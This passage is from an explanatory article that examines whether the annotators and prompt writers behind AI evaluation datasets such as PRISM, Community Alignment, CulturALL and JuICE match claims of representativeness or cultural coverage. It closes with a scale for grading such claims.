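The UK sample was fairly close to the census. It had too many White people aged 55–64 and too few over 65, but the two errors largely cancel out if the age groups are merged. The US sample had too many White and middle-aged people and too few in the "Other" category. That label is misleading because the category includes Hispanic people, the largest ethnic minority in the United States.

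The team then tried to build better-matched samples from the people it had. For each combination of age, gender and ethnicity, it calculated how many people a census-matched group of 300 would contain and drew that many at random, or took everyone if there weren't enough. It could not solve two problems: the target number of Black women aged 18–24 was 0.83, and there were no Asian women aged 45–54.

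Rebalancing also left out people from over-filled categories, and with fewer than 300 people eligible in either country, the new samples couldn't reach their target size. Weighting would have kept the excluded people but reduced the effective sample size, and it couldn't have supplied the missing women either.

A dataset user could easily miss this. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, describes the original samples as 300 people per country, matched to quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. That was the plan, and it's a fair summary for a paper about something else, but a user who needs the actual number of people should look it up for the version of the sample they are using. The follow-up also brought back only 530 of the original 1,500 participants, so its sample may not match the census even if the original sample did in 2023.

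PRISM does very well on the last of the six steps because nobody dominates the dataset. The subset with equal numbers of each conversation type contains 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people. Each person has either three or six conversations, so 977 people must have six and 269 must have three. By the measure of concentration used earlier for prompt writers, this is equivalent to 1,183 equally active people.

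### Whether the mix of people changed the prompts

PRISM also provides evidence on whether people from different backgrounds write different prompts, a question that the studies of prompt writers left open. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, though 30% of prompts fit none of them. They then estimated how each topic's popularity varied with gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, controlling for conversation type.

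Of the estimated differences, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%:

- Women and non-binary people wrote more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did.
- Older people wrote more about elections and travel than younger people.
- Black participants wrote less about climate change than White participants.
- People born in the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

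These are differences in frequency, and people from varied backgrounds wrote about every topic. Among small groups of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One group contained versions of "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

An unbalanced group of prompt writers would therefore probably change how much of a test covers each topic, but seldom remove a topic entirely. The pattern might be different in a test of everyday tasks, because PRISM participants were instructed to spend a third of their conversations on their values and another third on something controversial, subjects where people's backgrounds seem most likely to matter.

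In a separate analysis, the team tested whether a representative panel makes better decisions. It drew small groups from each national sample, let each group choose its favourite of 21 chatbots by average rating, and measured how much other people in the sample liked the choice. Groups of 10 made bad choices more often than groups of 100. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the whole sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone.

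Groups of 100 White Americans made slightly better choices for the US sample as a whole than representative groups did, but worse choices for people who weren't White. A panel can therefore make good choices for the population on average but poor ones for a minority, and a single average score would not show this.

### Community Alignment: what "balanced" covers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot replies. The annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper describes the samples as balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries and calls the dataset the most representative of its kind.

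The Indian data show why a user should check which sample a claim of representativeness refers to. Men make up 69.0% of the full Indian sample and 53.9% of the balanced one, compared with about 51.5% of India's population in the 2011 census.

| | Men | Women | Distance from the 2011 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Indian sample | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.175 |
| Balanced Indian sample | 53.9% | 46.1% | 0.024 |

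The balanced sample matches the population's gender split closely enough for almost any purpose. The full sample is nearly as lopsided as the invented one at the start, so someone who downloads all the comparisons and calls them "balanced" would be wrong.

Using the full sample with weights may still be better. Reducing the share of men from 69.0% to 53.9% by removing men and keeping every woman would mean discarding about a third of the people. Weighting the full sample to the same proportions would leave an effective sample size of about 90% of the original. The advantage of a smaller, balanced sample is that nobody has to remember to apply the weights.

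"Balanced" is ambiguous, since it can mean equal numbers in each category or the same proportions as the population. The two are almost identical for gender but can differ greatly for ethnicity, and official figures on ethnicity may not exist. The French and Italian censuses don't ask about it, so they can't support a claim that contributors match either country's population on ethnicity. A team can still recruit a mix of ethnic groups in those countries, but it should describe this as coverage and list the groups it used.

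The paper also reports a separate survey that readers could confuse with the dataset. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, and Zhang and colleagues call these samples nationally representative. YouGov matched them on more characteristics, including education and region, but on race only in the United States. Participants saw replies that the researchers had selected by hand, and their answers are not among the comparisons in Community Alignment.

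| Sample | Matched or balanced on | Examples of what the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, UK and US | Age, gender and ethnicity, one at a time | Education, religion, region |
| PRISM, other countries | Gender, in 25 of 31 studies | Age, ethnicity, education, religion |
| Community Alignment, balanced samples | Age, gender, ethnicity | Education, region, religion |
| YouGov survey | Age, gender, education, region; race in the US | Religion, income |

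Religion is missing from every row, and it could easily affect how people judge a chatbot's replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. A panel could match India's population exactly on age and gender and still include far too few religious people for its judgments of such replies to represent those of the population.

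Equal numbers of people don't guarantee equal numbers of comparisons. The dataset deliberately includes many conversations per annotator, which is useful for studying individual preferences. Before making any claim about the 233,319 comparisons, a user should count how many came from women in each country.

### The dispute over quota samples

PRISM's UK and US samples are quota samples. Prolific fills a preset number of places in each category with people who have joined its site and choose to take part. Survey researchers disagree about whether such a sample can be called representative.

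The case against a claim of representativeness rests on how contributors were recruited. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so the sample should resemble the population even on characteristics that nobody measured, within a calculable margin of error. Quota sampling controls only the characteristics chosen for the quotas. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard class it as non-random and say that this makes generalising from it harder, though they accept it as useful when the people needed are rare or hard to recruit. In 2010, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research advised against claiming that online panels are representative when people choose to join them.

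Defenders of such a claim can reply that "representative" has never applied only to random samples. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote an OECD definition that recognises two senses, one based on the method of selection and one meaning "typical in respect of certain characteristics, however chosen". Random samples are also subject to self-selection, since most people now decline when a pollster contacts them.

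Statistical adjustment can work well even when a sample is unrepresentative. During the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled hundreds of thousands of Xbox users, 93% of whom were men. After adjustment, the researchers' estimates were close to those of conventional polls.

The Xbox poll corrected for characteristics that are strongly related to how people vote, including party and past vote, an advantage that evaluation datasets usually lack. Hu and Collier found that background and attitudes explained most of the variation in reported votes in that election, but personal characteristics explain very little of the variation in offensiveness ratings. Matching a panel to the census on age, gender and ethnicity therefore accounts for very little of what makes people's ratings differ.

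This weak relationship also means that a modest imbalance in age or gender may harm a set of ratings less than it would an election poll. The larger worry is that people who join a panel differ from people who never would. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were all active internet users who chose the task and worked for hourly pay. Census data can't show whether such people are also more patient with chatbots or harder to offend.

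Dataset makers can avoid most of the dispute by describing what they did instead of claiming "a representative sample". For example, a reader can check every part of "a quota sample of 300 UK adults from Prolific, matched separately to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity".

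## Testing a claim of inclusive or cultural coverage

Many dataset makers claim coverage rather than a match with the census, describing their annotators as diverse or their test as covering dozens of cultures. Any claim of coverage needs a list of groups and their counts. Sometimes a reader also has to look at the items.

### Giving "diverse" a meaning

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets presented as diverse and found that only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. Even that standard is easy to meet, because a team can explain why it wants diversity without stating what would count as achieving it. About three quarters of the datasets came with no discussion of the limitations of their collection method.

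For nearly half of the datasets (48.5%), the evidence of quality was a model's results. Zhao and colleagues object that a model can improve by learning a shortcut, so its results may reveal little about how diverse the data is. Developers of evaluation datasets can make the opposite mistake of treating low scores as a sign of cultural depth, even though wrong reference answers would also lower scores.

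The review stops at September 2022 and includes training data, so its percentages may not hold for current tests. Its proposed remedy is still useful. Zhao and colleagues borrow it from measurement theory, which social scientists use for things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. For a test of everyday advice, it could work like this:

1. Define the term. "Diverse writers" becomes "writers who grew up in at least three regions of each country".
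2. Choose a measure. The team asks where each writer lived longest before the age of 18, and sets a minimum of five writers per region. Such details vary more than readers might expect. Among datasets that claimed diverse weather, one used nine categories and another used three.
3. Check reliability. Two people who sort the writers' answers into regions should get the same result, and a second round of recruitment should produce a similar mix.
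4. Check validity. Other people from a region should recognise the customs in its prompts. The team should also be able to separate the region from things that have nothing to do with it. If one woman wrote every prompt from northern Ghana, nobody can tell the region's customs from her personal habits.

Some common quality checks work against diversity. Zhao and colleagues describe a dataset of opinions whose makers excluded workers who failed test questions with known answers. This removes careless workers, but may also remove people who read a sentence differently from the researchers. High agreement among workers is therefore a good sign when questions have one correct answer, but an ambiguous sign when the dataset is supposed to capture different views.

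A reader also has to establish whether a claim is about a dataset's items or its contributors. Zhao and colleagues use *Segment Anything* as their worked example. *Segment Anything* claims geographic diversity for its photographs, and it infers each photograph's country from the caption with software that could confuse the country of Georgia with the US state. All 130 annotators worked in Kenya, but this doesn't count against the claim, which is only about the photographs.

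### Sixteen resources and their intended users

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes the people who supply a resource's content from the people whose needs its results should inform. A claim of coverage depends on the second group, because that group determines who should be represented. For example, documenting that questions come from one country's medical exams doesn't establish whether the scores apply to clinicians elsewhere.

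The audit covers 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, DROP and TruthfulQA, and five collections of captioned images. Two people scored the public documentation of each resource, giving 1 point for mentioning a type of information and 2 for providing it in a form that outsiders could inspect, such as metadata fields or annotation protocols.

| Type of information | Resources that mention it | Resources that provide it in inspectable form |
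|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 16 | 16 |
| Intended users or setting | 16 | 0 |
| Annotators | 9 | 0 |
| Spelling, date and other regional conventions | 4 | 1 |

The 9 of 16 resources (56.2%) that earned the point for annotators did not necessarily report demographics. A resource could earn it by describing its annotators' expertise or pay, describing quality control, or stating that no humans had annotated it. The figure also combines tests with image collections, which are mainly training material. Between 4 and 9 of the 11 tests earned the point, depending on how many of the five collections did. Combining the two does not affect the zeros, which apply to both tests and collections.

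When a contributor profile is missing, the items can provide some evidence. Nayeem and Rafiei searched the 11 tests for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms made up from 62.4% of the matches in MedQA to 94.4% in TruthfulQA. This doesn't show where the writers lived, and only 7.59% of TruthfulQA's items contained any match. But it gives reason to question a claim that these tests reflect how people write English around the world.

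Scoring can also penalize regional spellings and date formats. Nayeem and Rafiei took 12 correct answers from DROP and rewrote them with another spelling or date order, such as "21 April" for "April 21". The official exact-match scorer accepted only four of the rewritten answers. A more lenient official score, which gives credit for each matching word, averaged 77.2%. A test could therefore recruit writers in Lagos or London and still mark their usual date format as wrong. The 12 answers were chosen because they could be rewritten, so they can't show how much a chatbot's overall score would change.

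### CulturALL: 51 regions, 15 volunteers

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of "2,610 samples in 14 languages of 51 regions". The questions concern everyday situations, such as choosing flowers for a festival in China. The team reports working with "annotators from a wide range of countries, regions, and linguistic backgrounds", who were both prompt writers and validators. They wrote questions, made easy ones harder and checked one another's work.

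An appendix lists all 15, who were volunteers from universities and industrial research labs.

| Language | Volunteers | Connection with the language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2 Chinese nationals | Native speakers |
| Arabic, Belarusian, Bengali, Kazakh, Khmer, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Vietnamese | 1 each: Moroccan, Belarusian, Bangladeshi, Kazakh, Cambodian, Malaysian, Russian, Serbian, Vietnamese | Native speakers |
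| English | 1 Chinese national | 20 years' study, 5 years' residence |
| Japanese | 1 Chinese national | 10 years' study, 1 year's residence |
| Korean | 1 Chinese national | 10 years' study |
| Spanish | 1 Chinese national | 8 years' study |

The claim about 51 regions holds for the subject matter of the questions. GPT-4o, a language model, assigned the region labels, and people checked them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some regions have few questions.

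The claim about the annotators is harder to accept. The 15 annotators have ten nationalities between them, so about 40 of the 51 regions have no annotator, and six of the 15 are Chinese. The profile doesn't give age or gender, although Lin and colleagues list both, along with religion and social class, among the factors that grouping people by region misses.

They also write that every volunteer who wasn't a native speaker had lived and studied among speakers of the language for more than five continuous years. But their table lists one year of residence for the Japanese volunteer and none for the Korean and Spanish volunteers. This contradicts the sentence as written, though they may have meant years of study anywhere.

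Fifteen people could cover so many regions because much of the material came from existing sources. GPT-4o rewrote questions from six older datasets and drafted others from web pages, mostly posts on the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu. People with excellent local knowledge may have written the older questions, in which case their profiles belong in the documentation of the older datasets.

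The web pages are another reason for doubt. The team searched for them in Chinese, using one country for each language, and used Saudi Arabia for Arabic. A question about Saudi life could therefore have started as a Chinese post and passed through GPT-4o. The only Arabic speaker on the list is Moroccan and may know Saudi Arabia well, but nothing in the profile indicates this.

Selecting for difficulty makes local checking more important. A question counted as hard if at most one of three language models answered it correctly, and hard questions went straight to the final review. A question with a wrong reference answer would easily pass this filter. Reviewers rejected 16.9% of the questions. Their four criteria covered the region and topic labels, the format requirements, the translation, and offensive content, but none specifically covered whether the answer was true of the place.

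Lin and colleagues report that chatbots did relatively well in Serbian and worse in Japanese. A native speaker worked on Serbian, while the Japanese volunteer had lived in the language community for one year. The chatbots may be less accurate about Japan's customs, or the Japanese reference answers may contain more mistakes. With one volunteer per language, nobody can separate the effect of the language from that of the volunteer, which is the same problem as with the writer from northern Ghana.

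### JuICE: which local residents?

*JuICE* (2026) tests language models as judges of cultural mistakes in other models' long answers. The abstract claims that these judges miss errors "that local residents readily identify". The evidence comes from 44 native speakers in four national groups, and the paper describes them much better than most papers describe their contributors.

| | United States | South Korea | Indonesia | Bangladesh | All |
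|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 44 |
| Women | 7 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Men | 3 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 23 |
| Under 25 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 28 |
| 25–34 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 35–44 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 or older | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last column shows 21 women and 23 men, but the country columns show that 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men and nine of the ten South Koreans were women. Each annotator judged answers about one country, so the Korean women did not offset the Bangladeshi men. Eight of the ten South Koreans were under 25, and nobody outside the United States was 45 or older.

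The rules for keeping an error made the imbalance in Bangladesh more serious. Two people read each answer, and an error marked by one stayed in the dataset only if the other agreed. The group had only one woman, so every error she found needed a man's agreement. The answers covered subjects such as family, food and work, where a woman in Bangladesh might easily notice something that a male student would not.

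"Local residents" also describes a broader group than the recruitment rules allowed. Annotators had to have spent at least half their lives in the country and know both English and the local language. A 24-year-old who left Dhaka at 12 would meet the first requirement. The team recruited mainly through universities and Prolific, and acknowledges that the dataset may over-represent errors that younger and more educated people notice. Its discussion of limitations does not mention gender.

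"Readily" also needs qualifying, because in the American part the second annotator accepted only 64% of the errors that the first had marked. The team removed the rest, so both annotators recognised every error in the final dataset.

### Can a few people stand for a culture?

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object to letting a few annotators represent a group's norms. They argue that an annotator's answer reflects that person's own relationship with a tradition, and that treating it as the group's answer hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion. They also argue that disagreement is part of cultural life, so a majority vote discards some of what a cultural test should record.

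Their evidence is a close reading of benchmarks they picked by hand. The text gives the number as 20, but the table has 21 rows, 16 of them ticked for this problem. The ticks are the researchers' judgements, so they show how widespread the researchers think the problem is. The table doesn't give the number of annotators. To show that the problem produces wrong labels, someone would have to relabel a benchmark with a larger and more varied group and count the answers that changed.

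Part of the objection is about numbers, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose *n* people drawn at random from a community all give the same answer. The largest share of the community that could plausibly disagree, at the usual 5% level, is:

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| People who all agree | Share of the community that could still disagree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

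One volunteer per language, as in most of CulturALL, provides almost no evidence about whether others would agree. The two people who approved an error in JuICE provide only a little more. These figures also make both datasets look better than they are, because the formula assumes that contributors were drawn at random. If the pool has no Bangladeshi women over 35, recruiting more people from it won't show what those women think.

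The other part of the objection is about power and position, and adding annotators would not fully answer it. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't dismiss cultural tests, but recommend involving communities in the design, publishing the reasons for labels and recording disputes instead of resolving them. A dataset that did all this could still support a claim about its contributors, though not about everyone of their nationality.

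JuICE shows how a national label can be too broad. In a story set in Indonesia, one model described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace. According to the annotation, the scent is instead associated with spirits and death, especially in Javanese culture. A reader who sees only the label "Indonesia" would miss that qualification.

### Do facts need fewer people than norms?

The objection arguably matters less for questions of fact. Establishing Cambodia's emergency number, for example, doesn't require a hundred Cambodians. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves distinguish tests of cultural knowledge from tests of preferences or values.

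If each local person has a 90% chance of knowing a fact, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 97% of the time. But if a community is split 60 to 40 on whether a custom is rude, a majority of three will side with the minority 35% of the time. All three will agree 28% of the time, which makes a divided community look united. Estimating the 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 randomly chosen people.

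*JuICE* allows a rough test with real annotators. It separates "thin" errors, which someone can mostly verify, from "thick" errors, such as a detail that feels out of place, which depend on interpretation. The table compares how often annotators accepted errors found by a colleague with how often they accepted those found by GPT-5.1.

| | US, English | South Korea, Korean | Indonesia, Indonesian | Bangladesh, Bengali |
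|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human-found errors that were thick | 70% | 48% | 45% | 36% |
| Human-found errors that the second annotator accepted | 64% | 79% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1's errors that annotators accepted | 86% | 92% | 88% | 93% |

Agreement between people was lowest where most errors were matters of interpretation and highest where most were verifiable. Annotators in every column also accepted errors found by GPT more often than errors found by other annotators. Across the dataset, only 24% of the errors GPT found were thick, compared with 46.5% of those people found. Both patterns are consistent with the reply.

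These results could have other causes. The Bangladeshi annotators were nearly all young men and might have agreed with one another for that reason. GPT-5.1 may also have written more persuasive explanations than a tired student did. Separate acceptance rates for thick and thin errors, judged by the same people, would be better evidence.

The first weakness of the reply is that people from the same background can share gaps in their knowledge. CulturALL's list of sample topics includes the deadline for filing a tax return, and ten students who have never filed one can't check the answer any better than three can. For questions like this, a link to the tax authority's website is better evidence than any contributor profile.

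Facts and norms are also hard to tell apart. Two people who classified JuICE errors agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. For example, one annotator thought it unrealistic for an American bus driver to direct traffic by shouting, and the paper lists this as a factual error. It classes a list of Indonesia's religions that left out two of the six officially recognised ones as a matter of interpretation, although anyone could look them up.

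CulturALL also mixes the two. Its sample topics include speed limits and emergency numbers, but also the meaning of two women holding hands in public. Every question must have an objective answer, so a team that writes one about the two women has to write it as if everyone in a country sees them the same way.

Very few contributors can be enough for factual questions, if they know the subject and someone can check their answers against a source. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a test of norms, for which the team should publish individual answers and limit its claim to the people who gave them.

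Some projects have enough contributors to support a broader claim. AlKhamissi and colleagues praise SEACrowd, a collaboration on South-East Asian language data with more than 400 contributors from the region. That number is good evidence that it was built by South-East Asians. A claim about any one language would need the number of contributors for that language.

Among the datasets discussed so far, the one in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* has the contributor profile that most closely matches its claim. It includes 150 or more people per community, and the paper claims only to cover the variation within each. If 5% of a community holds a view, a random group of 150 would almost certainly include someone who holds it. Recruitment was presumably not random, but the claim is modest enough to still hold.

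### Grading the claim

A reader can grade most coverage claims by asking three questions in order. The answers must come from figures for the role the claim describes.

1. Do the published figures conflict with the claim? If so, it is contradicted.
2. Does the documentation name the groups and count the contributors in each? If not, the claim is untestable, which doesn't make it false.
3. Do the counts include every group that the claim names or implies? If so, the claim is supported. If they include only some, it is supported for a narrower group.

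For questions about norms, a group with one or two members shouldn't count as included at the third step, because one or two people can't show whether the group agrees. For questions of fact, one well-informed person may be enough.

Each claim is graded separately, so one dataset can receive several grades. The table shows how the scale applies to CulturALL, JuICE, the hypothetical 500-prompt test set and a typical vague claim.

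| Claim | What the documentation shows | Grade | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturALL has questions about 51 regions | Region labels that people checked | Supported | No change needed |
| CulturALL's annotators come from a wide range of countries | 15 people, ten nationalities, six people from China | Supported for a narrower group | "Fifteen volunteers of ten nationalities wrote and checked questions. Ten of the 14 languages had a native speaker." |
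| CulturALL's non-native speakers had over five years of residence and study in the language community | One year's residence for Japanese, none listed for Korean or Spanish | Contradicted | "Four Chinese volunteers who had studied the language for 8 to 20 years worked on English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish." |
| Native speakers validated the errors in JuICE | 44 native speakers, and an error stayed only if its validators agreed | Supported | No change needed |
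| Local residents readily identify the errors in JuICE | Mostly people under 25, recruited mainly through universities and Prolific | Supported for a narrower group | "Native speakers, most of them under 25, agreed on these errors. In Bangladesh, 13 of 14 were men." |
| Local people wrote and checked the 500 prompts | Writers lived in Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya, but no validator ever had | Contradicted | "People in Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya wrote the prompts. Graduate students in Toronto who had never lived there checked them." |
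| "A diverse group of annotators labelled the data" | No counts | Untestable | "[Number] annotators from [places], aged [range], labelled the data." |

Some of the better wordings are less impressive than the originals, but they take no extra work and any reader can check them. They are also more useful to anyone reusing the data. For example, a team planning to test how well chatbots advise Bangladeshi women about family life would learn from the new wording for JuICE that it has to recruit women first.
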